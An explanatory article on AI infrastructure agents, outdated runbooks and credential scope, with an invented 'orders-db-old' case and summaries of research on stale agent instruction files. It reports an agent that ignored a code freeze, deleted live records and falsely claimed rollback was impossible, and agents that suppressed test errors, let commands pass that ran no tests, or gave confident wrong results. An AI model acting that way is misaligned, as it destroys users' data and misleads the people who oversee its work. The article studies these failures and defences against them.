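# Infrastructure agents, outdated runbooks and production API keys

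## What is an infrastructure agent, and what are runbooks and production credentials?

An infrastructure agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that inspects and changes servers, databases, networks or cloud services by running commands and calling APIs (interfaces through which one program sends requests to another). Companies use these agents to diagnose and repair production, the live systems that customers use. A separate copy used for testing is called staging. The agent usually works from runbooks, which are written procedures for routine operations or known faults. It also holds credentials, such as passwords, keys, tokens or certificates, which a system accepts as proof of who is calling. A runbook goes stale when a later change to the system makes a once-correct instruction wrong, and a credential may permit far more than the task needs. When an agent follows a stale instruction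 with a broad credential, neither the runbook nor the credential prevents it from carrying out the wrong step on the live system.

### The agent loop

Most of this work starts with an alert. Monitoring software measures production continuously and raises an alert when a figure crosses a threshold, for instance when a disk is 90% full. Traditionally the alert goes to an on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond. Where a company runs an infrastructure agent, the alert starts a cycle:

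1. The alert arrives, normally as a ticket whose text describes which threshold the system crossed and when.
2. The agent retrieves documents. Search software looks through the company's runbooks and past tickets for passages that match the alert, and adds them to the text that the language model receives.
3. The model proposes a command, such as a search of the logs or a request to restart a server.
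4. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the command. It attaches a credential and sends the request to the system concerned.
5. The result comes back. The harness adds the output or the error message to the model's input, and the model proposes another command, ends the work or hands the case to a person.

A language model on its own only produces text. It can affect production only through step 4, and the receiving system gets an ordinary request with a credential attached, much as if an engineer had typed it.

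*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a version of this loop in which the agent makes no changes to the system. D'Antonio and Xie ran it in a team of eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. Each automatic ticket included the times of the breach, the thresholds and a link to a runbook page. The agent had instructions to search the runbooks first, and could then choose among tools that searched logs and other parts of the application. It then posted a comment on the ticket for the engineer to read. The median time to a comment was 36 seconds, and the mean cost was about one cent per incident.

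*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator, an agent that takes in an alert, runs several investigations in parallel and selects a fix. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping services running. A separate gateway checks that the change is safe before carrying it out. AI Operator then waits for a set period and stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its operating limits, it passes the full history of its investigation to an engineer.

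The AWS agent advises and AI Operator can act, and this difference in authority matters more here than any difference in the models' skill. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision. A copilot only recommends, while a read-only investigator chooses and runs its own queries but changes nothing. A supervised operator makes a change after a person approves it, and a system with a "bounded closed loop" carries out pre-approved, reversible changes by itself. An engineer can ignore a copilot's mistaken comment on a ticket, but an agent that acts on the same mistake changes production. Human approval helps if the approver checks the fact that is wrong, but an approver who consults the same outdated runbook may not.

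### What a runbook contains

AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures*, a page of guidance for cloud customers, defines a runbook as a documented process for achieving a specific outcome. Its template has fields for the purpose, the tools and special permissions needed, the author, the date of the last update and an escalation contact, followed by numbered steps. A runbook for a known fault generally describes the symptom, the checks that confirm the fault, the remedy, and when to stop and escalate to someone with more knowledge or authority. Google's *On-Call* describes similar entries, which explain how severe an alert is and what it affects, and suggest ways to debug the fault and actions to take. Google wants an entry for every alert.

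Runbooks vary in name and format. Google calls them playbooks, and Microsoft calls them troubleshooting guides. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, treats "playbook" and "runbook" as synonyms, but AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* reserves "playbook" for finding the cause of a problem and "runbook" for fixing it. According to *AutoTSG* (2022), Microsoft's guides can contain commands, scripts, log queries, prose instructions and screenshots.

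People write runbooks for colleagues and rely on those colleagues to notice when something looks wrong. In *The loneliness of the long distance runbook*, Visser (2021) describes managing the engineers who ran a large social network. He hired a technical writer to improve the documentation, and after watching people work for a couple of weeks, she reported that nobody followed the runbooks. The runbooks turned out to be mostly fine, but the engineers knew things on the day that a runbook could not contain. For example, they knew that this week's release did not touch the static content, so they could skip the static content step, or that traffic was low, so they could update more machines at once.

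His other story comes from a travel website, where engineers followed a runbook too closely. One step was to copy a snippet of code from a Google Docs page and edit it. Google Docs had turned the plain quotation marks into curly ones, and the program that read the snippet could not interpret them and shut down. Every time someone made this mistake, a significant part of the fleet went down. Visser concludes that a runbook should describe how the system works and suggest an approach, and should never give the impression that people can execute it without knowing the system.

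D'Antonio and Xie write that no runbook can list every variable of an incident, so teams rely on the operator's intuition to fill the gaps. They think language models can fill some of these gaps, but that people tend to have a better sense of when to abandon a wasteful path. A model has a great deal of general knowledge about databases and servers, but it lacks information about one company's migration last month unless someone recorded it where the agent's search will find it, or the agent happens to run a query that reveals it.

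There are still good reasons to give agents runbooks. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment on a test system with deliberately injected faults, in which an agent that followed standard operating procedures located the fault in 64.01% of cases, against 35.50% for an agent without them. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and Gao, 2025) turned troubleshooting guides into structured graphs of steps for agents to execute, and cut execution time by 32.9% to 70.4% for guides whose steps could run in parallel. Procedures help by narrowing the search, but a wrong procedure is dangerous because it narrows the search to the wrong place.

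### An invented example: "orders-db-old"

The following case is invented. An online shop keeps its databases on a shared disk system, divided into volumes (sections of storage that each behave like a separate disk). The system sometimes fills up, and an engineer writes a runbook for it:

| Part | Text of the invented runbook |
|---|---|
| Symptom | Alert: database storage more than 90% full |
| Check | Confirm the figure on the storage dashboard |
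| Remedy | Delete the volume "orders-db-old" |
| Escalation | If storage is still more than 90% full, page the database team |

The runbook is correct when the engineer writes it. "orders-db-old" is a retired copy of the orders database, and deleting it is the quickest way to free space. The disk does not fill up that month, so the volume stays. Six months later the company carries out a migration, a planned move of data from one arrangement of systems to another, and afterwards "orders-db-old" is the live database that records every customer's order. Nobody renames the volume or edits the runbook.

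When the alert fires, an engineer who took part in the migration would recognize the volume's name and stop. Another engineer might still wonder why a retired volume was receiving thousands of writes a minute. An infrastructure agent retrieves the runbook page, and everything on it fits. The symptom matches the alert, the runbook's only check succeeds because the storage is full, and the volume in the remedy exists. The runbook doesn't check whether the volume is still a spare copy, because everyone on the team knew it was when the engineer wrote the page.

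### Authentication, authorization, scope and expiry

Suppose the model proposes the deletion and the harness sends it. What happens next depends on the storage system and the credential.

The storage system first establishes who is calling by checking that the credential is genuine and still valid. This step is called authentication. The system then decides whether the caller may perform the requested action, which is called authorization. This decision depends on the credential's scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. A scope can be as narrow as reading the size of volumes on one disk system, or as wide as doing anything to any resource in the company's account. Neither check assesses whether the deletion is a good idea. If an agent following the stale runbook has a credential that permits only reading, the storage system refuses the request, and the model receives an error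 message instead of a result. If the credential permits deleting any volume, the shop loses its orders database.

Expiry is the time after which a system stops accepting a credential. A static API key is a secret string with no expiry, so it works for whoever holds it until someone revokes it. A short-lived credential, which an issuing service creates for one session or task, expires by itself, usually within minutes or hours. What a credential can do while it is valid depends on its scope, so a ten-minute credential with permission to delete a database can still delete it, and a read-only key can't delete anything even if it lasts for years.

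An agent can come by its access in several ways, and they differ in who chose the scope.

The most orderly arrangement is to give the agent its own identity. Administrators register it as a separate caller, decide what it may do, and can later find its actions in the logs under its own name. Google requires this of its agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that agent identities must be distinct from those of human users and that agents receive only the permissions they need, when they need them. This limit on permissions applies the principle of least privilege, which says that a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires.

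An agent may instead use an engineer's session. The engineer logs in to the company's cloud account and starts the agent in the same terminal, so the agent's commands run with all of the engineer's permissions. For a senior database administrator, these can include deleting any volume. If the agent deletes one, the deletion will normally appear in the logs under the engineer's name. Google forbids its agents to use their developers' standing credentials because, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, one errant prompt could bring down Google's serving infrastructure worldwide.

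The agent may also find a key in a file. Scripts and configuration files often contain static API keys that engineers put there for another program, such as a nightly backup job. An agent that can read the file can use the key in a command, even though nobody decided to grant it that access. The key's scope reflects what the backup job needed, or what was convenient when someone created it. The storage system can't distinguish the agent from the backup job, because it accepts whoever presents a static key as the rightful holder. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems fail, lists misuse of delegated credentials and actions beyond assigned privileges among the typical security failures.

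In the invented case, the same agent with the same runbook might do no harm under its own identity, which has narrow permissions, but might destroy the orders database if it used the backup job's key.

### How far companies had deployed such agents by 2026

Most agents described in published research advise engineers rather than make changes themselves. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models and found 14 copilots, six read-only investigators and only two with authority to change anything. One of the two, Nissist, works from troubleshooting guides. It carries out the actions its tooling supports and leaves the rest to on-call engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 engineers on five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its own changes, and its developers tested it on interactive benchmarks. Neither has been through a controlled comparison in production.

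*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also covers computer networks, identified 13 systems that had been evaluated on operational work. One was a read-only copilot, seven were analysts that used tools to investigate, and five could propose changes or make limited ones. None demonstrated broad control of a live system without a person in the loop.

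Both surveys count published systems, so they are a poor guide to what companies run. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that some agents used in companies appear only in engineering reports and product documents, or nowhere. The AWS team's agent handled 232 tickets in 17 weeks, always as an adviser. Google says its AI Operator has handled "thousands of incidents". An engineer must accept the agent's proposal for critical operations, but the agent makes the change by itself for minor incidents. Google does not break the total down between the two. *AI in SRE*, a shorter account by Malesevic and Heiser, mentions agents that Google built for "navigating and executing playbooks", and others that in some cases fix faults autonomously. Google is describing its own systems, without outside verification, but these accounts are enough to establish that at least one very large company lets agents work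 from written procedures and change production without asking first.

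## Why does a runbook not restrain the agent that reads it?

The language model receives a runbook as text, but the system that carries out the model's commands never receives that text. The runbook can change what the agent tries to do, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on the agent's credential and the receiving system's checks.

### From the runbook to the API

Suppose that the online shop with the stale runbook rents its storage from a cloud provider, and that its agent holds a credential that permits deleting volumes. One delete request then goes through these steps:

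1. Search software finds the runbook page and copies the sentence "Delete the volume 'orders-db-old'" into the model's input. The alert is already there, along with the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before any task.
2. The model generates a command to delete the volume. The runbook's sentence has made this command far more likely than any other.
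3. The harness sends the request to the provider's API. The credential passes authentication and authorization, and the provider deletes the volume.
4. The API returns a success message. Storage falls below 90%, the alert clears and the agent closes the ticket.

The runbook has no influence after step 2. Jer Crane published a request of this kind in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, after an agent deleted his software company's database in April 2026. The request consisted of the hosting company's API address, a token, and one line with the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. It had no field for the reason for the deletion or the agent's instructions.

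*Policy evaluation logic* describes how AWS checks a request. AWS authenticates the caller, uses the information in the request to find the policies that apply, and then evaluates those policies. Policies are stored rules that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources. advancedweb.hu's *AWS IAM deep dive* reduces a sample request to three attributes: the caller ("user1"), the action (reading a stored object) and the resource (a file called "text.txt"). For the shop, these would be the agent's identity, the delete operation and the ID of "orders-db-old". AWS would reach the same result even if the runbook had forbidden the deletion, because the runbook's text is not part of the request.

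AWS denies every request by default. Within a single account, it looks for at least one policy that allows the request, according to *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. A broad policy that someone attached to the agent's identity two years ago and forgot can therefore let the deletion through, even if every newer policy is narrow. An explicit denial is safer against this kind of accident because it overrides any permission, including those added later.

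### Why a prohibition changes only the likelihood

Many companies would add a sentence such as "never delete production data" to the runbook or the system prompt. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of its input, and a clear prohibition makes a delete command less likely, often much less. But the model can still generate the command, and if it does, the harness sends it like any other.

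Even a small chance of a forbidden deletion matters when an agent handles many tasks. Suppose the runbook's prohibition cuts that chance to 1 in 1,000 per task (an invented figure). If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden deletion in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the agent's credential does not permit deletion and the provider's check works, the agent cannot delete anything with that credential, however often the model proposes it.

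Real failures are probably less evenly spread than this, because a prohibition works only where the model recognizes that it applies. The shop's runbook treats "orders-db-old" as a spare copy. A model that has read this can delete the live orders database with a command that, judging by its input, doesn't break the rule. Repeating the rule more forcefully would not help, because the model has false information about the volume.

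Crane's agent also had written safety rules, both in the coding tool's system prompt and in his own project's configuration. He concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and he wants the API gateway, the token system and the code that handles destructive operations to enforce the rules. Crane was blaming his suppliers when he wrote this, but Anthropic, which made the model he used, draws the same distinction in the documentation for its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt or in a project's CLAUDE.md file shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. It also describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who want to block an action to use a hook, which is code that runs before the action and can stop it.

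Claude Code also has permission rules, which the harness enforces regardless of any argument the model produces. A "deny" rule blocks a tool, an "ask" rule makes the harness wait for a person's confirmation, and an "allow" rule lets the tool run without confirmation. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match. These rules cover less than API permissions do, because a rule that blocks one command may miss a script that sends the same request another way, whereas the API can refuse the request however it arrives.

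### The Replit code freeze of July 2025

Replit sells a service that builds and runs applications from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using Replit's agent to build an app that held real records of executives and companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.

According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the freeze was an instruction in a file called replit.md for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change before making it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes part of it as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

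During the freeze, the agent ran the command "npm run db:push". Developers commonly give this name to a script that changes a database's structure to match an application's code, so the command does not indicate that data will be deleted. Lemkin then found that the database's records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies were gone. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had acted without permission because it panicked on seeing an apparently empty database. A model generates such explanations afterwards, when asked, so they are weak evidence of what caused the action.

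The agent could reach the live records because, at the time, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production. The team had never imagined this, according to the user's own account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. A person who asked the agent to experiment unknowingly gave it access to customers' data.

Lemkin got the data back through a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his July 19 post saying that "the rollback did work". According to heise, he told his followers that he had still lost about 100 hours of work.

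Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", Fortune reported. He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Replit would also compensate Lemkin.

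Separating the databases addressed the deletion more directly than the freeze. On July 20 Lemkin tried again to stop the agent from changing code, and wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such apps. By his account, the agent broke the new freeze seconds after he posted this. In a later article, SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own messages. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built personal project, and that Replit's introductory guide already described the rollback feature. Lemkin himself called the project a demo app. The accounts differ on one much-repeated detail. SaaStr says Lemkin warned the agent about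 the freeze eleven times in capital letters, but The Register reports that he mentioned the eleven warnings in a video about other errors, including a database full of fictional people.

Masad confirmed in his reply that the agent had the access to change live data and did so. The instruction was current and clear, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent was following outdated guidance. A better-maintained document would therefore not have prevented the deletion.

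Replit has since replaced the instruction with a restriction. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database, and it reads live data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because it can alter the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those alterations to production when the user publishes the app. The publishing tool first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the remaining protection depends on the user reading the warning. A user who renames a column and fails to confirm the rename at this point will lose the column's data.

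### Advisory and authoritative documents

The Replit file and the shop's runbook are both documents that an agent reads for guidance. In their survey of agents for network and IT operations, Bilal and colleagues sort such material by how far an agent should trust it. They class policy-as-code, signed configuration baselines and inventory records with a named owner as authoritative. Policy-as-code is a set of rules that a program can evaluate automatically, such as a file that lists who may delete which volumes. Runbooks, tickets and post-incident reports are advisory. Chat logs, documents from outside the company and log entries that users can influence are untrusted, partly because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

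Under the survey's rule on changes, an agent may use material classed as untrusted to form a hypothesis about a fault, but must not base a write operation (an action that changes the system) on it without an independent check. The rule does not forbid an agent to act on a runbook. For write operations, the survey recommends that the agent's search favor recent and authoritative sources, and that the company record each document's date, version and origin. According to the survey, stale instructions can be worse than none when they guide a change.

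Ranking documents still leaves the decision with the model, which might weigh them badly. The survey therefore proposes a "verification wall", a boundary that every write operation has to cross and that the agent cannot bypass. A check at this boundary takes four inputs and returns either "allow" or "deny":

g(a, E, Π, I) → {allow, deny}

Here a is the proposed action, E is the record of the agent's tool calls and their results, Π is the company's policy, and I is a set of invariants (conditions that must always hold). A runbook can appear in E as a retrieved document, but it cannot override Π or I. In the shop's case, an invariant that forbids deleting any volume with writes in the past 24 hours would block the request, even if the runbook lists the deletion as a step.

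This protection covers only conditions that somebody thought to write down. If the shop has no rule about recent writes, the check may allow the deletion. Authoritative sources can also become outdated, and the survey lists drift among the common failures of policies and configuration baselines. The wall is also a proposal, based on older methods of checking network changes. None of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined had been evaluated across the whole chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

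### Replacing a sentence with a control

Companies can still build many of the individual checks with ordinary tools. The runbook sentences below are invented, and each is paired with a control that would enforce the same rule.

| Runbook sentence | Enforced control | Result of a wrong request |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not change the production database." | Withheld permission: the agent's credential permits only reading | The database refuses the change |
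| "Restart web servers one at a time." | Tool with fixed parameters: it accepts one name from a list of web servers and waits until that server is healthy | The tool rejects any other server, or a second restart |
| "Never delete the orders database." | Deletion lock on the volume, which the agent has no permission to remove | The storage system refuses the deletion |
| "Make sure nothing is using a volume before you delete it." | Policy check: a program looks for recent writes before it accepts the request | The program rejects the request if it finds any |
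| "Ask before you remove a column that contains data." | Approval step in the publishing tool, as at Replit | The change waits until a person approves it |

The second control works only if the agent has no other way to restart a server. An agent with general command-line access could bypass the restart tool by running its own command. For this reason, Bilal and colleagues advise against giving agents broad command-line access by default, and prefer tools that accept only defined inputs and have a limited scope.

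The deletion lock would protect the shop's volume only if someone had placed it. When the runbook's author wrote the page, "orders-db-old" was a spare copy that didn't need a lock, so the migration team would have had to add one when the volume went live. A team that forgot to update the runbook could forget the lock as well. The check for recent writes measures the volume's present state, so it would catch the mistake even if nobody had updated anything. However, it would miss a live database that had received no writes during the period checked, such as an archive that customers only read.

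Controls also take work to build and maintain, and a strict one can block a legitimate repair. If a disk really is full of retired copies at three in the morning, an agent without permission to delete anything has to wake someone up.

### What written instructions can do that permissions cannot

A permission determines whether a caller may perform an action on a resource, but it doesn't help the caller choose between permitted actions. For instance, an agent with permission to restart any database server might still need to know that it should restart the standby server first, or that a burst of errors every Sunday comes from a payment company's maintenance and requires no repair. Bilal and colleagues note that runbooks and incident records also capture what evidence an organization wants before anyone attempts a fix.

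In the Replit case, for example, the agent falsely said that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin could have lost his data as a result, and no restriction on the agent's access would have corrected the statement. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget, and Replit gave it access to them. Separating the databases guards against another deletion, while the documentation makes the agent more likely to give users the right advice about recovery.

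Written instructions can also cover situations that nobody foresaw. An engineer can write "if you are unsure whether a volume is in use, stop and page the database team", and a capable model can apply this to a volume created later. Permissions and locks apply only to the actions and resources that someone has specified. Engineers can also change instructions quickly, which matters during an incident.

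Agents generally follow what they read, which is useful only while the runbook is correct. In the fault-finding experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, written procedures nearly doubled the share of faults an agent found, so the agent cannot have ignored them. Anthropic also says that specific, concise instructions produce more consistent behavior, though it gives no figures.

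## How do runbooks go out of date, and do agents notice?

A runbook usually goes out of date without anyone touching it, because the system changes and the text stays as it was.

### Why the text falls behind

At the online shop, the migration team changed the storage, but the runbook belonged to the engineer who had written it six months earlier. The team had little reason to search the company's documents for "orders-db-old", and the engineer may never have heard that the volume was now used for something else. Many companies divide the work this way. The people who change a system often don't know which pages they have made outdated, and the people who wrote those pages don't always hear about the change.

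Nothing breaks when a runbook becomes wrong. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) contrasts documentation with code, where compilers and automated tests run against every change, so a mismatch between two parts of a program soon produces an error. Documentation has no such checks, and people update it by hand, often incompletely and only when they happen to think of it. A runbook for a rare fault may go unread for a year, so the first person or agent to discover a mistake may be the one following it during an incident.

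Even editing a page may not remove its outdated lines. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, traced three outdated lines in files that software projects keep for their coding agents. After the lines became wrong, the projects edited those files 2, 4 and 13 times but left the lines in.

Document search can also lead agents to outdated pages, because search software commonly ranks pages by how closely their words or meaning match the query and ignores their age unless somebody builds that in. Suppose the shop's database team does write a new page after the migration, called "Freeing space on the new cluster". The alert still reads "database storage more than 90% full", which is word for word the symptom in the old runbook, so the old page may well rank first. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes the same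 problem in code, where a written rule and old code may contain different versions of one fact, with nothing to mark which is current.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software, published a contributor's account of a day's discussion among senior reliability engineers in Bengaluru. It describes runbooks that go out of date as soon as the infrastructure changes, and calls them "arguably worse than none" because they encourage confident but wrong action. This is opinion from an event, but researchers have since tested a similar idea.

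### How common stale instructions are

Companies rarely publish their runbooks, so outsiders cannot easily count the stale ones. Researchers have instead studied instruction files for coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. These files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, list a project's build and test commands, code locations and conventions. The agent loads them at the start of every session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories, or 26.3%. (A repository is a project's code and its change history.) Instruction files resemble runbooks in that somebody writes down a command or a location once and an agent acts on it much later.

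Treude and Baltes looked for stale references in 612 instruction files from a random sample of 356 repositories. They used DOCER, an existing program that checks ordinary documentation against code. It extracted the names of functions, files and scripts from each instruction file, then searched for each name both in the code from when the project first added the file and in the current code. A name counted as stale if it appeared only in the earlier code.

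DOCER flagged only about 1.3% of references as stale (230 of 18,048), but each repository had about 50 checked references on average, and 82 of the 356 repositories (23.0%) had at least one flagged. Among those 82, the median was one stale reference and the maximum was 20.

Treude and Baltes acknowledge that the 23.0% figure is rough. One of them checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and judged only 32 to be genuine. Most of the others were common words that had once appeared somewhere in the code. The method also misses any reference added to the file after its first version. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the result as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a measure of how common the problem is. The method also cannot detect a name that still exists but now refers to something else, so "orders-db-old" would pass.

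*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that 24 of about 100 files had not changed since the day they were added, although work had continued on all of those projects. Most of the files were edited regularly, and an unedited file may still be correct.

Instruction files go out of date even in well-staffed projects. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) traced examples in two of them. Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For the next 13 days, a file in its repository still listed React 18 and directed agents to skip the newer patterns. In the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, an instruction file directed agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. The maintainers eventually corrected both files.

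### Three possible results of a stale step

The harm a stale instruction causes depends on how the system responds when an agent follows it. The deletion step in the shop's runbook could have three outcomes, depending on what the migration did with the volume and how the shop's tools respond.

| State of the system after the migration | Effect of the deletion step | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
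| The volume is gone | None | An error: no such volume |
| The volume is gone, and the shop's deletion script counts a missing volume as already deleted | None | "Success" |
| The volume is now the live orders database | The shop loses its orders | "Success" |

A visible error is the least dangerous of these, because the agent learns that the runbook doesn't match the system and can look for the right volume or page an engineer.

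A failure that looks like a success is harder to handle, because the agent carries on as if it had freed some space. It may still notice the problem if it checks the storage figure afterwards.

Even that check misses the error when the step acts on the wrong thing. Deleting the live database frees space, so usage drops below 90%, as the agent expected from the runbook. To notice the mistake, the agent would have to check something the runbook never mentions, such as whether customers can still place orders.

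### Three real stale lines in 732 runs

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied what agents do with stale lines that real maintainers had left in real projects. They searched GitHub, the largest site for publishing code, for active repositories whose instruction file named a path (the address of a file or folder) that had since moved. The line had to ask the agent to do something, and the project needed a working set of automated tests. Three lines met all the conditions:

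- The instruction file of pyflow, a tool that analyzes Python programs, gives a command for running one group of tests. The tests moved to a different folder on July 14, 2026, and the command still names the old one.
- The instruction files of cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, give the location of a particular piece of code, which has since moved to another file.
- The instruction file of aghub, a project in the Rust language, lists the steps for adding a component and puts the new code in a folder that has since moved. A second instruction file in the same repository already has the new location.

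The researchers prepared 22 bugs for agents to fix, eight each in pyflow and aghub and six in cog. Most were small defects they had planted themselves. Agents worked on each bug with three versions of the instruction file, in which the stale line was left in, corrected or removed. Everything else stayed the same. The agents were two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code. The researchers ran each combination of bug, file version and model five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. Each run used a fresh, isolated copy of the project. The agent received only a bug report and the instruction file, which Claude Code loads automatically, and it could run commands without asking permission.

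The table gives the number of runs in which an agent used the outdated path.

| Instruction | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The tasks explain much of the difference between the projects. Every repair in pyflow ends with running the tests, so the agents needed a test command and took the one in the file. Sonnet copied it whole in 35 of its 40 runs. The bugs in cog were near the code that the stale line describes, but no repair required that code. The researchers had chosen those tasks as a contrast, so the zero for cog does not mean that agents notice when a location is out of date.

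In aghub, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the fault. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku searched for it by name and used the old folder in 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still used the old folder in 12 of 20, although the report also named the module that now contains the function.

Someone reading their messages would have struggled to tell why the agents went to the wrong place. Agents used a stale path in 133 runs and mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two of them.

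### A test command that tested nothing

The outdated command in pyflow failed but appeared to succeed. When a program finishes, it returns an exit status, a number that indicates whether it worked. The test program could not find the old folder, ran no tests and returned a failure. But the agents had passed its output through another program, usually "tail", which keeps only the last lines of a text. The command shell normally reports the exit status of the last program in a chain, and that program had worked, so Claude Code recorded the whole command as successful.

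At least one such call occurred in 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. In all 40 of Sonnet's runs, the output of the first such call did show that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Haiku often discarded the error message by adding an error-suppressing instruction to the command.

Sonnet's first check of the finished repair ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, and in none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. Sonnet then ran real tests in all 19 runs, probably because the printed message revealed the problem. An infrastructure agent that accepted the exit status and closed its ticket would leave the repair unverified.

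The missing folder in aghub was easier to spot. Claude Code flagged it as an error in 20 of the 24 Haiku runs that went there, and in 13 of the 31 Sonnet runs.

### Why the success rate hid the problem

Researchers usually score coding agents by whether the finished code passes the project's tests. By that measure, the stale test command did no harm. The agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs in each condition, whether they had the stale command, the corrected one or none. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same code change, character for character, so reading the code closely would not have revealed any effect of the stale command either.

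Sonnet did more work with the stale command, typically needing 7.8 tool calls, compared with 5.8 for the corrected one. This finding is tentative because the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and Haiku's runs varied too much for Mehtiyev and colleagues to detect any extra effort.

The stale line could be corrected with a one-line edit, but until somebody makes that edit, each session that reaches the line wastes a few calls. The agents found the current path in 130 of the 133 runs that had used the old one, typically within two calls and mostly by searching the repository. Their final reports mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of those runs. None of the reports recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

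Whether the agent told the user about the stale command depended on when it encountered the problem. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into the command while checking its fix, and it told the user in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vaguer, Sonnet ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and told the user in none of 20 runs.

The agents had a fair reason for leaving the file alone, since their task was to fix a bug. Haiku noticed other outdated parts of aghub's file in 22 runs and often explained that it had left them because they were outside the task. An engineer fixing an urgent problem might do the same, but would remember the wrong line the next day. An agent's next session normally starts with the same file and no memory of having found the error.

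### Why correcting a line worked better than deleting it

Deleting old runbooks may help less than correcting them. In the experiment, deleting stale lines removed most of their effect, but agents working on aghub still went to the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. No file mentioned the folder any longer, but the layout of the remaining code suggested that it would be there. In pyflow, deleting the stale test command saved Sonnet no tool calls compared with leaving it in, because the model used them to find a working command. Only correcting the line avoided both problems.

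Mohammadi and colleagues found a similar ranking in a different experiment. They gave agents a project whose existing code followed the better practice, such as storing money as a whole number of cents to avoid rounding errors. One group of agents also had a written standard that agreed with the code, another had a standard that required the worse practice, and a third had only the code. Across 30 trials and 3,385 scored decisions, the agents chose the better practice every time with the correct standard, in 33% of decisions without a standard, and never with the wrong one.

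So a wrong standard was worse than none here, which supports the engineers' remark about stale runbooks. The 33% also shows that the agents inferred little from the code alone.

An agent with no instructions may also guess at what to do when it should stop. In another part of the study, Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a task required. The agent reported that it was blocked in 17 of 46 runs, including all eight with Claude Opus. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never reported this in its eight runs and produced a confident, wrong result each time.

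### Agents that noticed and followed the file anyway

The agents soon found out that something was wrong in pyflow and aghub because the old folders no longer existed. An agent gets no such warning from an outdated instruction about how to write code, because it can still carry out the instruction in full. The shop's situation is closer to this second case, because the deletion works.

Xu and Wu tested instructions of this sort in 40 small Python projects they built. In each, the existing code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might record messages with Python's logging system while the file specified plain "print" commands. Adding the requested feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds. For each kind, the conventions in the code and the file were swapped in some projects, so a model's bias toward one convention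 could not explain the result. The agents tested were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol.

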